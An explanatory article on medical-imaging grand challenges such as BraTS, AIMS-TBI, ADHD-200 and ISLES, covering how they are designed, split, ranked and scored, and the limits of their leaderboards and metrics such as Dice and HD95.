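# Medical-imaging grand challenges as machine-learning benchmarks: tasks, data splits, rankings and their limits

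## What is a medical-imaging grand challenge, and how is one run?

A medical-imaging grand challenge is a public competition in which research teams use the same set of medical scans to tackle one precisely defined problem, such as outlining a brain tumour or aligning two scans of the same head. The organisers withhold the answers for some cases, score every team on those cases and publish a ranking. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2025) counted 249 such competitions between 2018 and 2023. The brain was the most common subject, and two thirds of the competitions took place at the annual meeting on Medical Image Computing and Computer Assisted Intervention (MICCAI).

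Most challenges use either computed tomography (CT) or magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans. CT builds an image from X-rays sent through the body at many angles. MRI uses a strong magnetic field and radio waves, and the operator can make different tissues look bright by changing the timing of the radio pulses. Both produce a three-dimensional grid of voxels, the 3D version of pixels, each with one brightness value. Segmenting a tumour means marking which voxels belong to it.

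### From private scans to a shared test

For a long time, researchers tested new methods for analysing medical images on their own scans. Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018) point out in *Is the winner really the best?* that this made fair and direct comparison impossible. If one researcher's patients have larger and more obvious tumours than another's, the two accuracy figures are barely comparable. A researcher who already has the correct answers can also keep adjusting the method until it reproduces them.

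The first known remedy dates from the late 1990s. In *Comparison and evaluation of retrospective intermodality brain image registration techniques*, West, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (1997) compared programs for registering brain images, which means aligning two images of the same head so that each point in one matches the same point in the other. They collected CT, MRI and PET scans (PET maps a radioactive tracer) of patients about to have neurosurgery at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. These patients had markers implanted in bone that showed up on every scan, so the Vanderbilt team could work out an accurate alignment from the markers alone. The team then erased the markers from the scans and sent the scans over the internet to collaborators elsewhere, who had to align them without the markers.

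The collaborators could learn the marker-based answer only after they sent back their alignments. To score an entry, the Vanderbilt team picked a point in the MRI scan, used the markers to find the same point in the CT or PET scan, and then used the collaborator's alignment to map it back to the MRI scan. The error was the distance between this point and the original one. West and colleagues concluded that the programs could often produce satisfactory results, but that someone still had to look at each result to guard against large errors.

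The project's later history shows that a challenge with withheld answers works only while someone is there to score submissions. According to RIRE's *Retrospective Image Registration Evaluation Project*, the website that now hosts the Vanderbilt scans, anyone can download the images, and the true alignments remain "sequestered". But nobody maintains the service that evaluated submissions, so new ones can't be scored.

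The name "grand challenge" came to the field in 2007, when MICCAI hosted a workshop in Brisbane called *3D Segmentation in the Clinic: A Grand Challenge*. In a live contest at the workshop, teams had three hours to segment the liver in ten new CT scans. Prizes of $1,000, $350 and $150 went to the best automatic systems. SLIVER07's *MICCAI 2007 Grand Challenge Results* ranks two interactive systems, in which a person guides the computer, first and second, followed by two semi-automatic ones. The best fully automatic system came fifth, with 68.03 points to the leader's 74.67, and the last automatic one scored 4.58. Human help could plainly raise a score, so a ranking of automatic methods needs some assurance that no person helped.

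### BraTS and AIMS-TBI

The best-known series on the brain, the Brain Tumor Segmentation challenge (BraTS), began at MICCAI in 2012 with gliomas, tumours that arise from the brain's supporting cells. Ten teams took part in the first year and 78 in 2020, according to the organisers' design document for 2025, *The Brain Tumor Segmentation (BraTS) Cluster of Challenges*. In 2021 there were more than 1,000. That year the challenge gained the backing of the Radiological Society of North America and the American Society of Neuroradiology, and ran partly on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. The organisers credit much of the increase to those changes.

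Since 2023, BraTS has been a group of challenges. The organisers have added metastases (tumours that have spread to the brain from elsewhere), meningiomas, children's tumours and patients from sub-Saharan Africa, along with tasks on microscope images and on generating artificial scans. The 2025 edition had twelve tasks, and the 2026 edition is smaller. The host event's programme, BrainWorks' *The Brain Abnormality Workshop*, lists five challenges: three on segmentation (metastases, children's tumours, and generalisation across tumour types), one on pathology and one on inpainting (filling in a missing part of an image).

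BraTS shares that event with AIMS-TBI, a much smaller competition to find damage from moderate to severe traumatic brain injury. The damage may be in one spot or spread through both halves of the brain, and it includes bruises, bleeding, scarring and the tracks of surgical drains. The organisers restrict the test to T1-weighted MRI scans because the participating research sites most often have that type. For 2025 they had 892 images. AIMS-TBI's *Automated Identification of Mod-Sev TBI Lesions 2026* reports that fifteen teams uploaded 60 entries during validation and nine submitted a final model.

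### The design document

Organisers start work on a challenge many months before any team sees a scan. For the 2026 conference, MICCAI's *Call for Challenges* required a letter of intent by 15 December 2025 and a full proposal by 9 January 2026. Reviewers returned first comments or early decisions on 6 February, organisers had two weeks to revise, and final acceptances followed on 13 March. Organisers must submit the proposal through a structured online form, and MICCAI rejects without review any document that is incomplete or differs from the one the form generates.

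Maier-Hein and colleagues listed 53 facts that a reader needs to interpret a challenge, such as who produced the reference answers and how the organisers computed the ranks, then checked 150 challenges held up to the end of 2016. Organisers of a typical task had reported 64% of the items. For two thirds of the tasks, organisers did not describe how the annotators had produced the reference answers, and for 85% they did not say whether teams could train on additional data. Most of the 53 items went into a structured submission form for MICCAI 2018.

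The current form and the field's reporting guideline both carry the name of the Biomedical Image Analysis ChallengeS (BIAS) Initiative. All organisers fill in the same headings, so a reader can compare the BraTS entry with that of the first AIMS-TBI, *Traumatic Brain Injury Lesion Segmentation*, heading by heading. Organisers distinguish the patients for whom they intend the method (the target cohort) from the patients whose scans they have (the challenge cohort). They also state who can see the test answers and whether their own colleagues may compete. In the 195-page BraTS document for 2025, the organisers allow themselves and their immediate groups to enter, but not to win prizes or be formally ranked.

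After acceptance, MICCAI's challenge group registers the design on Zenodo, a public research archive, where the BraTS plan appears as *MICCAI 2025 Lighthouse Challenge*. From then on, organisers must justify and document any change to the metrics or the ranking, and MICCAI must approve it. Without this rule, an organiser could choose the formula after seeing the results. Escalante, Guyon and colleagues (2024) concede in *Challenge design roadmap*, a guide for organisers of machine-learning competitions generally, that review does not guarantee quality. They value it mainly because it makes organisers think about what they may have overlooked.

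### Cases, answers and data sets

The basic unit of a challenge is the case. In BraTS a case is the set of MRI scans of one patient at one point in time, so a patient whom the hospital scanned before and after surgery can supply two cases. Each case in the glioma task contains four scans:

- a T1-weighted scan, which gives a general picture of the anatomy;
- a second T1-weighted scan after an injection of contrast agent, which brightens tissue where the agent leaks out of the blood vessels, as it does in many active tumours;
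- a T2-weighted scan, on which fluid is bright;
- a FLAIR scan, a variant of T2 that suppresses the signal from free fluid, so that swelling in the brain stands out.

The scans come from ordinary clinical practice at several American hospitals, which used different machines and settings. Before release, the organisers remove the skull and other non-brain tissue from the images, align the four scans and resample them to voxels of one cubic millimetre.

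Every case has a reference annotation, against which the organisers score each entry. In the BraTS glioma task, it divides the abnormal area into four parts. The enhancing tissue brightens with the contrast agent, and the non-enhancing core consists of dead tissue and cysts inside it. The surrounding zone is bright on FLAIR and is usually a mixture of swelling and infiltrating tumour. The resection cavity is the hole that surgery leaves. The organisers also score two combinations. The "tumour core" is the enhancing tissue plus the non-enhancing core, roughly what a surgeon would remove, and the "whole tumour" adds the surrounding zone.

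An annotator draws these outlines by hand or corrects an automatic program's first draft, then passes them to an approver. The approver, a board-certified neuroradiologist (a radiologist who specialises in the brain and nervous system), signs them off or sends them back. The "truth" in a challenge is therefore a careful professional judgement that nobody has checked against the tissue itself.

The organisers then divide the cases into three sets. Teams receive the training set with its answers and use it to build their programs. They receive the validation images without the answers and can upload predictions to get a score. The hidden test set decides the final ranking, and in BraTS the teams see neither its images nor its answers. The plan for the 2025 glioma task was 2,800 training cases, 400 validation cases and 800 test cases.

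### From release to ranking

These are patients' scans, so access comes with conditions. The BraTS organisers report that all patients gave informed consent and that ethics boards at the contributing hospitals approved the release. They planned to publish the data under a licence that lets anyone reuse it with credit, but to ban commercial use of data from any hospital that objected to those terms. Teams in AIMS-TBI fill in a request form and agree to data-use requirements. The data can be less available than planned. In the BraTS forum thread *May I ask how could download the BraTS 2025 datasets*, Zhang asked how to obtain the scans for research, and one complaint in the thread was that much of the 2023 and 2024 data had become unavailable while the 2025 data had not yet appeared.

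The two calendars look like this:

| Stage | BraTS 2025 glioma task (planned) | AIMS-TBI 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Release of training cases | 1 April | 15 May |
| Start of validation | 1 April | 30 May |
| Deadline for the short paper | 31 July | 23 July |
| Deadline for the program | 15 August | 23 July |
| Event at the conference | 23–27 September | 1 October |
| Deadline for the final paper | 15 October | not stated |

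(The AIMS-TBI date reflects a late move. In its call MICCAI had announced Abu Dhabi, 4 to 8 October; MICCAI's *FAQs* (2026) explain that the board relocated the conference to Strasbourg and brought it forward by a week, after a review prompted by the situation in the Middle East.)

During validation, BraTS teams may submit as often as the platform allows, checking a public leaderboard and adjusting their methods between attempts. This is useful for development, but it gradually makes the validation score less reliable, because teams keep changes that happen to suit those particular cases. Escalante and colleagues therefore advise organisers to choose the winner on a fresh test set and keep its scores secret until the end.

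Two papers from the 2026 metastasis task distinguish validation results from final rankings. *Region-Wise Logit Fusion and Utility-Gated Refinement for Brain Metastasis Segmentation* (2026) describes a method trained on 1,295 cases and scored through the challenge website on 179 validation cases. Because those scores had influenced the choice of method, the paper calls the results "selection-aware development estimates". *Pre- and Post-Treatment Brain Metastases Segmentation Using nnU-Net with Post-Processing* (2026) reports a place in the leading tier of the validation leaderboard for three tumour regions, but warns that this is not a final ranking. A claim to be at the "top of the BraTS leaderboard" is therefore unclear unless it specifies which leaderboard.

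AIMS-TBI uses the validation phase to check that each team's program runs and produces output in the right form. The organisers tell teams not to treat it as a preliminary test of their method. Each team gets two submissions per phase.

For the final phase, the BraTS organisers run each team's program on the hidden cases themselves. They planned to do this only for teams that had already submitted a short paper describing their method, and to allow two submissions per team. They convert the scores into ranks and test whether the differences between teams are larger than chance would produce. They announce the top three at the conference and, at least for 2025, don't make the lower ranks public. When a lower-placed team asked in Zhang's thread for its position, an organiser replied that the final ranking covers only the first three.

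The last step is publication. BraTS teams can publish their methods in the conference proceedings, with the test results added, and the organisers write a journal article on each challenge as a whole. Reinke and colleagues found a median of 1.6 years between the opening of a challenge and the publication of its paper, and they found no such paper for 43% of challenges.

### Programs instead of predictions

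In the older kind of challenge, the organisers gave teams the test images but kept the answers secret, and teams sent back their predictions. A team could look through the images, find where its program had failed, and correct the outlines by hand. It could also adapt its program to the peculiarities of those scans, or run several versions and submit the most plausible result for each patient. Organisers who received only the finished outlines had almost no way of detecting this. The three-hour limit in Brisbane made such practices harder but is unlikely to have ruled them out.

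With container submission, the team submits a package that holds its program and all the other software the program needs, so that it runs the same way on another computer. The organisers run the program on the hidden scans, using their own machines, and collect the output. BraTS admits only fully automatic methods, and container submission enforces this rule because no team member is present when the program processes the test cases. CHIMERA-Agent's *Challenge timeline*, from a 2026 challenge outside brain imaging, requires teams to submit a container and bars them from submitting predictions directly.

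According to Reinke and colleagues, more than 70% of tasks each year until 2021 required participants to submit predictions. In 2023, 75% required them to submit the algorithm or its code.

Containers also show that the winning program exists and works on someone else's computer. BraTS teams agree that the organisers may publish their containers, and outsiders can now run many of them on their own suitably prepared scans using a software package called the BraTS orchestrator. However, if a test patient's scans were already in circulation and a team trained its program on them, putting the program in a container does not remove what it learned. The BraTS organisers acknowledge that they used parts of their test set in earlier editions, but say they never made those parts public.

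### Small fields and very large ones

Challenges vary widely in size and prize money. Half of those in the survey by Reinke and colleagues had 12 teams or fewer, and the median at conferences such as MICCAI was under 20. The average on Kaggle was 1,289. The AIMS-TBI winner in 2026 receives $500 and a brain trophy, with $250 for second place and $100 for third, while Maier-Hein and colleagues mention prizes of up to €1 million on Kaggle.

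The significance of a first place therefore depends on how many teams entered and who they were. The winner of AIMS-TBI 2025 beat eight other final entries, probably all from specialists, and a strong group that didn't enter that year would not appear in the table. A Kaggle winner has beaten many more teams, which together have tried far more of the possible methods. But when a thousand teams enter, some will do well on a given set of cases partly by luck, and the winner is likely to be the luckiest of the good teams.

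### What readers take from a leaderboard

Once the ranking is published, researchers treat the winner as the "state of the art" and compare new methods with it, as Maier-Hein and colleagues observe. They usually infer that the winning method is better than the ones below it, but the ranking shows only how certain programs scored on certain patients. Another few hundred patients might have reversed the first two places. A program's score also depends on the team's choice of training data, computing power and persistence, as well as on the method's central idea.

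Some readers go further and expect the method to work on scanners and patients outside the competition. Organisers can encourage this expectation, as when *The Brain Tumor Segmentation (BraTS) Cluster of Challenges* promises rankings that "truly reflect real-world performance". The scans do come from routine care at several hospitals, which gives the claim some support. But if the same hospitals supply both the training and the test cases, a good score is weak evidence of how the method would perform at other hospitals.

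A challenge score measures agreement with the reference annotation, not whether patients would do better or doctors would save time. Even a high score therefore does not show that the problem is solved or that a clinic could hand the work over to the program. Challenge entries do sometimes reach the clinic. MammoScreen, a product for reading mammograms that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared, grew out of a challenge entry, but only after further development. The organisers of AIMS-TBI do not claim that their problem is solved. The best model of 2025 reached an average Dice score of 0.637, on a scale where 0 means no overlap with the reference outline and 1 means a perfect match. On scans that contained lesions, the best figure was 0.515. The organisers called the result an improvement on the first year and ran the challenge again.

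## How are the tasks chosen, and what does that choice leave out?

A challenge's organisers choose the disease, the type of image and the kind of answer it will cover before any team sees a scan. Reinke and colleagues examined those decisions for the 249 challenges in their survey, which together set 458 tasks. (They report 241 challenges in their methods section, but the same number of tasks.) Two of 30 observers independently coded each challenge from its website, design document and publications, and a senior colleague settled disagreements.

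### What organisers choose

Segmentation made up 39% of tasks. Classification, which assigns a whole scan to a category such as "tumour" or "no tumour", came next with 21%. Detection, which finds an object without tracing its outline, made up 13%. MRI supplied the images for 35% of tasks and CT for 21%. The brain was the subject of 30% of tasks, three times the share of either the eyes or the colon.

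Challenge tasks use MRI more often, and ultrasound less often, than doctors do. In the United States in 2016, older adults had 139 MRI scans, 428 CT scans and 495 ultrasound scans per 1,000 people, so MRI made up 13.1% of the three types and ultrasound 46.6%. Among challenge tasks that used one of the three, MRI's share was 4.4 times as high, at 58.0%, while ultrasound's was 7.3%. Reinke and colleagues call the comparison illustrative, since it covers one country and leaves out X-rays and every other kind of image.

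The scans also come from a small part of the world. Some 70% of tasks used data from the United States, followed by China (16%), Germany (13%), and the Netherlands and the United Kingdom (10% each). By continent, the survey compares as follows with the world's population:

| Continent | Share of world population | Share of tasks with data from there |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 59.6% | 28.4% |
| Africa | 17.2% | 1.0% |
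| Europe | 9.6% | 75.8% |
| South America | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| North America | 4.7% | 75.3% |
| Oceania | 0.6% | 2.4% |

The European figure looks high, given that no single European country exceeded 13%. It may count a task more than once if several European countries contributed scans. Africa and South America are nearly absent whether or not tasks were counted this way.

Other gaps are harder to see because organisers report little about their patients. For 41% of tasks they did not describe the study population at all, and for 49% they did not say how they selected the cases. They reported the proportion of men and women for only 30% of tasks.

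Reinke and colleagues suspect that organisers favour problems that are easy to measure and feasible to study over those that matter most in the clinic. They attribute the brain's lead as a challenge subject to the large open collections of brain scans that already existed, rather than to the burden of brain disease. They also point out that doctors seldom outline structures by hand in routine care, and that an outline is mostly a step towards other tasks, such as measuring a volume.

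The evidence for this reading is circumstantial, and the authors say that their study cannot establish what caused the pattern. They do find smaller data sets where labelling takes more work, with a median training set of 175 cases for segmentation and 450 for classification. But organisers do not simply avoid laborious labelling, since segmentation is the most common task. They more likely choose it because an expert can draw an outline from the scan alone. Tasks on predicting how patients will fare also require follow-up records, and these tasks are rare. Among tasks with a known training-set size, 173 were segmentation and 12 were prediction.

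These choices still matter after the competition ends, because other researchers reuse the data when they can. Organisers had made 81% of the data sets public, but among tasks whose licensing the observers could interpret, 80% had some inconsistency. For 20% of tasks, different sources gave different licences for the same data, and for 8% a licence existed but the data were no longer available. Reinke and colleagues did not track later reuse, so they cannot say how much the available data have influenced research.

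### From a clinical question to a label

Before a patient with a brain tumour has radiotherapy, clinicians must decide how much tissue to irradiate. Challenge organisers turn this decision into a task, marking the tumour on an MRI scan, and choose a target label, the outline that a neuroradiologist approved. Whether the winning program would help the patient depends on how well the task reflects the clinical decision and how accurately the outline shows the tumour.

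Better performance on a well-defined task can still make no difference to treatment. Mendrik and Aylward (2018), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, give the example of a program that finds a tumour's edge slightly but significantly more accurately than its rivals. Radiotherapists irradiate a safety margin around the tumour, and the improvement may be too small to let them reduce that margin.

The label can also stand for something other than what the clinician wants to know. In the DaT Parkinson's Challenge, for instance, the target is a reader's report on the scan, not the disease. The BraTS organisers acknowledge a milder version of this problem in *The RSNA-ASNR-MICCAI BraTS 2021 Benchmark on Brain Tumor Segmentation and Radiogenomic Classification* (Baid, Ghodasara and colleagues, 2021). They define the tumour regions by how they look on the images and note that the regions "do not reflect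 strict biologic entities". Some living tumour, for example, does not brighten with contrast agent.

Finally, a label may be correct and clinically important but describe something that leaves no visible trace in the scan, in which case no method can score well. Two brain-imaging challenges had problems of this kind.

### ADHD-200: a diagnosis without the scans

In 2011 a group of research sites held a competition to diagnose attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), which clinicians diagnose from behaviour. According to the organisers' report, *The ADHD-200 Consortium* (2012), teams received 776 training cases from eight sites, 285 of them with ADHD. Each case had a structural MRI scan and a functional one, taken at rest, which tracks blood oxygen as a rough measure of brain activity. Teams also received details such as age, sex, handedness and IQ.

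For each test case, teams had to choose between "typically developing" and two types of ADHD. They earned one point for a correct answer and half a point for recognising ADHD but naming the wrong type. The maximum score was 195. Twenty-one teams submitted predictions.

A team from the University of Alberta got the highest score, 124, with an entry that did not use the scans. Brown, Sidhu and colleagues (2012) report in *ADHD-200 Global Competition* that they tried a range of imaging methods on the training cases, but none did as well as a simple statistical formula using age, sex, handedness, IQ and scanning site. The organisers considered the entry outside the intended rules and named a team from Johns Hopkins University the winner, with 119 points.

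The formula worked because of how the sites had recruited people. In the training set, 79% of people with ADHD were male, compared with 53% of those without it, and their average IQ was 106, compared with 114. The site also helped predict diagnosis. Washington University had contributed 61 typically developing people and nobody with ADHD, while Pittsburgh had contributed 95 typically developing people and six with ADHD.

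Brown and colleagues calculate that a program that calls everybody healthy would have been right for 55.0% of the 171 test cases whose diagnoses the organisers later released. The figure for the full test set must be about the same, since the Johns Hopkins results imply that roughly 107 of the 195 people were healthy. That is much higher than the 33% to 38.75% that the organisers took as chance when they concluded that the teams had comfortably beaten it.

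| Method | Correct diagnoses | Points (out of 195) |
|---|---|---|
| Call everybody healthy | about 55% | about 107 |
| Average entry | 49.8% | not stated |
| Best entry using scans | 60.5% | 119 |
| Best entry without scans | 62.5% | 124 |

The average entry therefore did worse than calling everybody healthy. The winning program correctly classified 94% of the typically developing people but only 21% of those with ADHD. The organisers called the first figure "a fantastic result", although calling everybody healthy would have scored 100% on the first group and 0% on the second.

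The difference between 60.5% and 62.5% is about four people, which could easily be luck, so it doesn't show that brain scans contain no information about ADHD. Brown and colleagues later used the training cases for an easier problem, separating people with ADHD from people without it. Their best imaging method was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 64.2% for calling everybody healthy and 75.0% for predicting from the personal details.

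Even that modest success with the scans is hard to interpret because, as the psychologist Russell Poldrack pointed out, an imaging method may be detecting traces of sex or IQ in the brain rather than of the disorder. To find out, organisers could match the groups on those characteristics, or test whether adding the scans to the personal details improves the prediction. *Network, Anatomical, and Non-Imaging Measures for the Prediction of ADHD Diagnosis* used both scans and personal details in 2011 and came only fifth.

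There may also have been too few cases. Each functional scan contained about 70 million numbers after processing, and Brown and colleagues had only 668 scans of good enough quality. Several of their methods diagnosed every training case correctly but did no better on new cases than calling everybody healthy, so they had memorised the training cases instead of learning a general pattern. Twelve earlier studies of psychiatric diagnosis from functional MRI reported a median accuracy of 86%, but they had a median of 39 participants, and researchers can choose the people in such a small group to be much more alike.

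The task also differed from clinical practice, where clinicians rarely have to tell a child with ADHD from a healthy volunteer. They usually see a child who is struggling at school, and ADHD is one of several possible explanations. The organisers make a similar point in defence of imaging, arguing that sex and IQ would no longer be enough if there were more than two possible answers. But this also means that a high score for an imaging method in the same competition would have been weak evidence that it could help in a clinic.

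### MGMT: a genetic marker that may not show on MRI

The second case is a BraTS 2021 task on predicting from MRI scans whether the MGMT gene is methylated in glioblastoma, the most common aggressive brain cancer in adults. The gene produces an enzyme that repairs DNA, including some of the damage that the chemotherapy drug temozolomide does to the tumour. In about half of patients, chemical tags called methyl groups silence the gene, and the drug tends to work better. Detecting this methylation currently requires a laboratory test of tumour tissue. If an MRI scan could detect it before surgery, doctors could plan treatment earlier.

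Teams received the four standard MRI scans and a label for each patient, methylated or unmethylated. The organisers ranked them by AUROC, the chance that a program gives a randomly chosen methylated tumour a higher score than a randomly chosen unmethylated one. Guessing gives 0.5. *Validation of MRI-Based Models to Predict MGMT Promoter Methylation in Gliomas* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports that 1,555 teams entered and the best reached 0.62. Kim and colleagues ran the first- and second-placed programs on 400 patients from their own hospital in Seoul, and the programs scored 0.562 and 0.512.

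They also trained 420 models of their own, varying the training data, the type of neural network, the choice of scans and the random seed. For 60% of the models, the AUROC was not significantly different from 0.5. The highest AUROC was 0.645, but it came from one of five runs that differed only in their random seed. Those five runs averaged 0.517, and the lowest was 0.459.

Poor labels could explain some of this. According to Baid and colleagues, the hospitals used different laboratory tests with different cut-offs. One test measured the average methylation at a group of sites in the gene and counted anything above 10% as positive. Another covered 17 sites and had a threshold of 2%. The same tumour could therefore be labelled methylated at one hospital and unmethylated at another, which the organisers list as a limitation. They could give teams only a yes-or-no label for each tumour.

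Mixed tests are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The labels from Seoul were clearly informative, since the median time to progression among glioblastoma patients there was 514 days for those with methylated tumours and 328 days for those with unmethylated ones. Yet when Kim and colleagues trained and validated their models on the Seoul patients alone, the best combination of network and scans averaged only 0.578.

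A shortage of data is harder to rule out. Merging the Seoul and BraTS patients raised the total from 585 to 985 without a significant improvement, but that is still few for networks with tens of millions of parameters.

The main argument that the signal is missing is a comparison with another genetic feature of these tumours, a mutation in the IDH gene. Other groups have identified that mutation from conventional MRI with 87% to 92% accuracy, so the scans can reveal some genetic differences. The comparison is weaker than those figures suggest, because always answering "no mutation" would have been right for the 76% of patients in Seoul who had no IDH mutation. The BraTS data also had no IDH labels, so nobody could run the comparison on the same patients.

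Kim and colleagues conclude that conventional MRI cannot predict MGMT methylation, but the evidence better fits the statement in their list of limitations that they cannot call such prediction impossible.

Results since then have mostly been poor when researchers tested on separate patients:

- *Quality assessment of the MRI-radiomics studies for MGMT promoter methylation prediction* pooled 26 studies and found an average of 0.78, but significantly lower values in studies that tested their models on patients from elsewhere.
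- In *Development of A Radiomic Model for MGMT Promoter Methylation Detection in Glioblastoma*, the score fell from as much as 0.89 on the training set to 0.59 on the test set.
- An earlier study had reported 94.7% accuracy. The review *From Voxel to Gene* lists it with an AUROC of 0.58, after a published correction.
- *Multi-Channel Postoperative MRI and Deep Transfer Learning to Distinguish Glioblastoma Recurrence*, from September 2026, reports 0.532 from scans taken after surgery.

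The best recent counter-evidence is *Radiomics and Deep Learning Interplay for Predicting MGMT Methylation in Glioblastoma* (2025), which reports 0.77 on a subset of patients with hand-drawn tumour outlines. If that result holds up elsewhere, there is some signal after all, though the paper describes it as too weak to guide treatment.

A task like this is of little use for comparing competitors. In Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar's *ReX-MLE* (2025), AI agents scored between 0.454 and 0.547 on this task, against 0.600 for the human benchmark. Those agents are now a year old, but a much better agent would score about the same if the scans hold almost no information.

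### What baselines can rule out

A low score may mean that the scans contain no signal, that the labels are wrong or that there are too few cases. One easy check that helps narrow this down is whether the score beats a chance baseline, which is the score of a method that learns nothing. For AUROC this baseline is 0.5, and for accuracy it is the share of cases with the most common answer. In ADHD-200, the wrong chance baseline made disappointing results look encouraging.

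A no-image baseline is the score of a method that uses only facts such as age, sex and hospital. If it matches the scores of the imaging methods, a good imaging score is no evidence that the scans helped. If the imaging methods do badly but these facts predict the label well on new cases, the labels cannot be pure noise and there are enough cases to learn at least a simple rule. The problem then probably lies in the scans, or in the difficulty of learning from millions of numbers per patient.

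If both kinds of method are near chance, comparing against baselines cannot settle the question. This may well be the case with MGMT, because average age was almost identical in the two groups in Seoul, so age would not have helped. Organisers would then need other checks, such as having a laboratory repeat the test on the same tissue to see how often the label changes, or training on steadily larger groups of patients to see whether the score is still rising.

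Escalante and colleagues advise organisers to try a simple baseline themselves before launching a challenge, and to avoid tasks that are trivial or too hard. A baseline would probably have exposed the problem with ADHD-200. The advice is more debatable for MGMT, because although the task turned out to be too hard, the failure of 1,555 teams to get beyond 0.62 is much better evidence than a series of small studies with promising results.

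### Insight and deployment

Mendrik and Aylward propose judging challenges by the kind of conclusion they can support. They call a challenge an "insight" challenge if it has a small or non-random set of cases, an uncertain reference or an indirect metric. The leaderboard of such a challenge cannot show how well a method solves the medical problem, but the challenge can still show which kinds of method look promising, for example if most of the top quarter share an approach, and how to build a better data set.

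A "deployment" challenge is meant to find a program that is ready for use. Its cases should be a large enough random sample of the patients in question, and its reference and metrics should represent the real problem. After the ranking, the organisers should also use held-out data to test whether the program solves that problem. Adding cases alone won't turn the first type into the second, because it doesn't correct poor labels.

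ADHD-200 and the MGMT task are insight challenges by this definition. The ADHD-200 organisers pooled scans that the sites had collected for other purposes, and acknowledged that this was not ideal.

In the 2026 edition of ISLES, a series on ischaemic stroke that began in 2015, teams outline infarcts, the areas of brain tissue that die when a stroke cuts off their blood supply (*Ischemic Stroke Lesion Segmentation Challenge (ISLES) 2026*, 2026). The organisers say they want to turn successful programs into standalone software for clinical use. They planned for about 2,000 T1-weighted MRI scans from more than 60 centres, covering the first hours after a stroke through to the chronic stage. This would give teams more than twice as much training data as an earlier attempt at the same task.

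That is a very large and varied collection by the standards of the field, but it is not a random sample of stroke patients, because it depends on which centres had suitable scans and agreed to share them. Almost no challenge would pass Mendrik and Aylward's test on this point, so it is more useful to ask how the patients in the collection differ from those on whom the software would be used.

The choice of scan matters more. The organisers say infarct outlines can help decide who is eligible for treatment to restore blood flow, which has to happen within hours. A fresh infarct is often hard to see on a T1-weighted scan, and doctors usually rely on CT or on diffusion-weighted MRI, which reveals it much earlier. The 2022 edition of ISLES used diffusion-weighted scans. The 2026 task is therefore better suited to the organisers' other purposes, such as following patients up and planning rehabilitation,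 than to emergency treatment.

The data include clinical variables, and the organisers planned to analyse how the programs' outlines relate to patients' outcomes after the conference. They have done some similar work before, testing programs from the 2022 edition on real-world patients and building software from them. But teams compete on their outlines, so the winning program may not be the one whose results best predict how a patient will recover.

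## What do the scores measure, and against whose answers?

Teams in BraTS and ISLES submit outlines, which the organisers score with a formula that compares each one to a reference outline. Every formula in common use misses some kinds of error, and the score also depends on who drew the reference.

### Overlap and distance

The Dice score compares P, the set of voxels that a program marks, with R, the set in the reference:

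Dice = 2 × |P ∩ R| / (|P| + |R|)

Here |P| is the number of voxels in P, and P ∩ R is the set of voxels that belong to both P and R. Suppose a patient has one tumour of 10,000 voxels and another of 50, and a program outlines the first perfectly but misses the second. The overlap is 10,000 voxels, so the Dice score is 20,000 / 20,050, or about 0.998. Despite this near-perfect score, a radiotherapist who relied on the outline would leave the second tumour untreated.

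Dice also depends on the size of the lesion. If a program draws a cube-shaped lesion one voxel too small on every side, it scores 0.68 when the cube is ten voxels wide and 0.92 when it is 40 voxels wide. A program's average therefore depends partly on which patients are in the data set. The Shifts Challenge's *Normalised Dice Similarity Coefficient* describes a correction that adjusts each patient's precision (the share of marked voxels that really are lesion) for the amount of lesion the patient has.

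The Dice score doesn't depend on where the wrong voxels are. A hundred stray voxels at the tumour's edge lower the score as much as a hundred on the other side of the brain, so organisers usually add a score based on distance.

To compute HD95, software measures the distance from every point on the surface of each outline to the nearest point on the other outline's surface. It then takes the 95th percentile:

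HD95 = the distance, in millimetres, that 95% of these measurements do not exceed

The cut at 95% keeps a single stray voxel from determining the score, but it can also hide a whole lesion. If both tumours in the example are roughly round, the missed one supplies only about 1.4% of the measurements. These fall within the discarded 5%, so HD95 is 0 mm, a perfect score. If the missed tumour had been 400 voxels, it would have supplied about 5.5% of the measurements, and HD95 would have been roughly the distance between the two tumours.

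The normalised surface Dice, or NSD, is the share of the two surfaces that lie within a chosen tolerance of each other:

NSD = (length of P's surface within the tolerance of R's + length of R's surface within the tolerance of P's) / (total length of both surfaces)

In three dimensions, NSD uses area instead of length. In the example, NSD is about 0.99. Organisers can set the tolerance to the difference they would expect between two careful readers, so that programs are not penalised for trivial deviations. Beyond the tolerance, however, a 3 mm error lowers the score as much as a 60 mm error.

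Both distance scores also depend on the software used to compute them. *MeshMetrics* (2025) reports that, for the same pair of outlines, common open-source tools can differ by more than 100 mm on the Hausdorff distance (HD95 without the cut) and by 30 percentage points on NSD. NSD scores from two papers may therefore not be comparable unless both used the same code.

### Why BraTS scores each lesion separately

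In 2023 the BraTS organisers introduced lesion-wise scores, explaining that the earlier ones were "biased for large lesions" and that finding small ones matters just as much in the clinic. The formula is:

lesion-wise Dice = (sum of the Dice scores of the individual lesions) / (TP + FN + FP)

TP is the number of lesions the program found, FN the number it missed and FP the number it falsely marked. Each missed or falsely marked lesion adds 0 to the sum and 1 to the denominator. The score for the patient in the example is now (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5, and it would be 0.33 if the program had also falsely marked a lesion.

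*The Brain Tumor Segmentation - Metastases (BraTS-METS) Challenge 2023* (Moawad, Janas and colleagues) describes the first use of these scores on brain metastases. For HD95, each missed or falsely detected lesion counted as 374 mm, roughly the diagonal of a BraTS image. The example patient's HD95 would have risen from 0 mm to 187 mm.

The organisers also needed rules for what counts as one lesion. Their software first enlarged the reference outlines by one voxel, so that fragments next to a tumour would count as part of it, and then treated each connected group of voxels as one lesion. It left out lesions below two cubic millimetres, because a stray voxel in the reference is probably an annotator's mistake. In 2024 the BraTS organisers began enlarging the predicted outlines as well.

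Detection scores also depend on how much overlap counts as finding a lesion. The official software for the 2026 metastasis task requires an overlap of 0.2, according to *Pre- and Post-Treatment Brain Metastases Segmentation Using nnU-Net with Post-Processing*. In the forum thread *Instance-based Evaluation of Dice and F1 Score* (AWinder, 2024), an organiser of a stroke challenge gives a threshold of 50%, measured as the overlap divided by the combined area. One challenge's detection rate may therefore be based on a much stricter criterion than another's.

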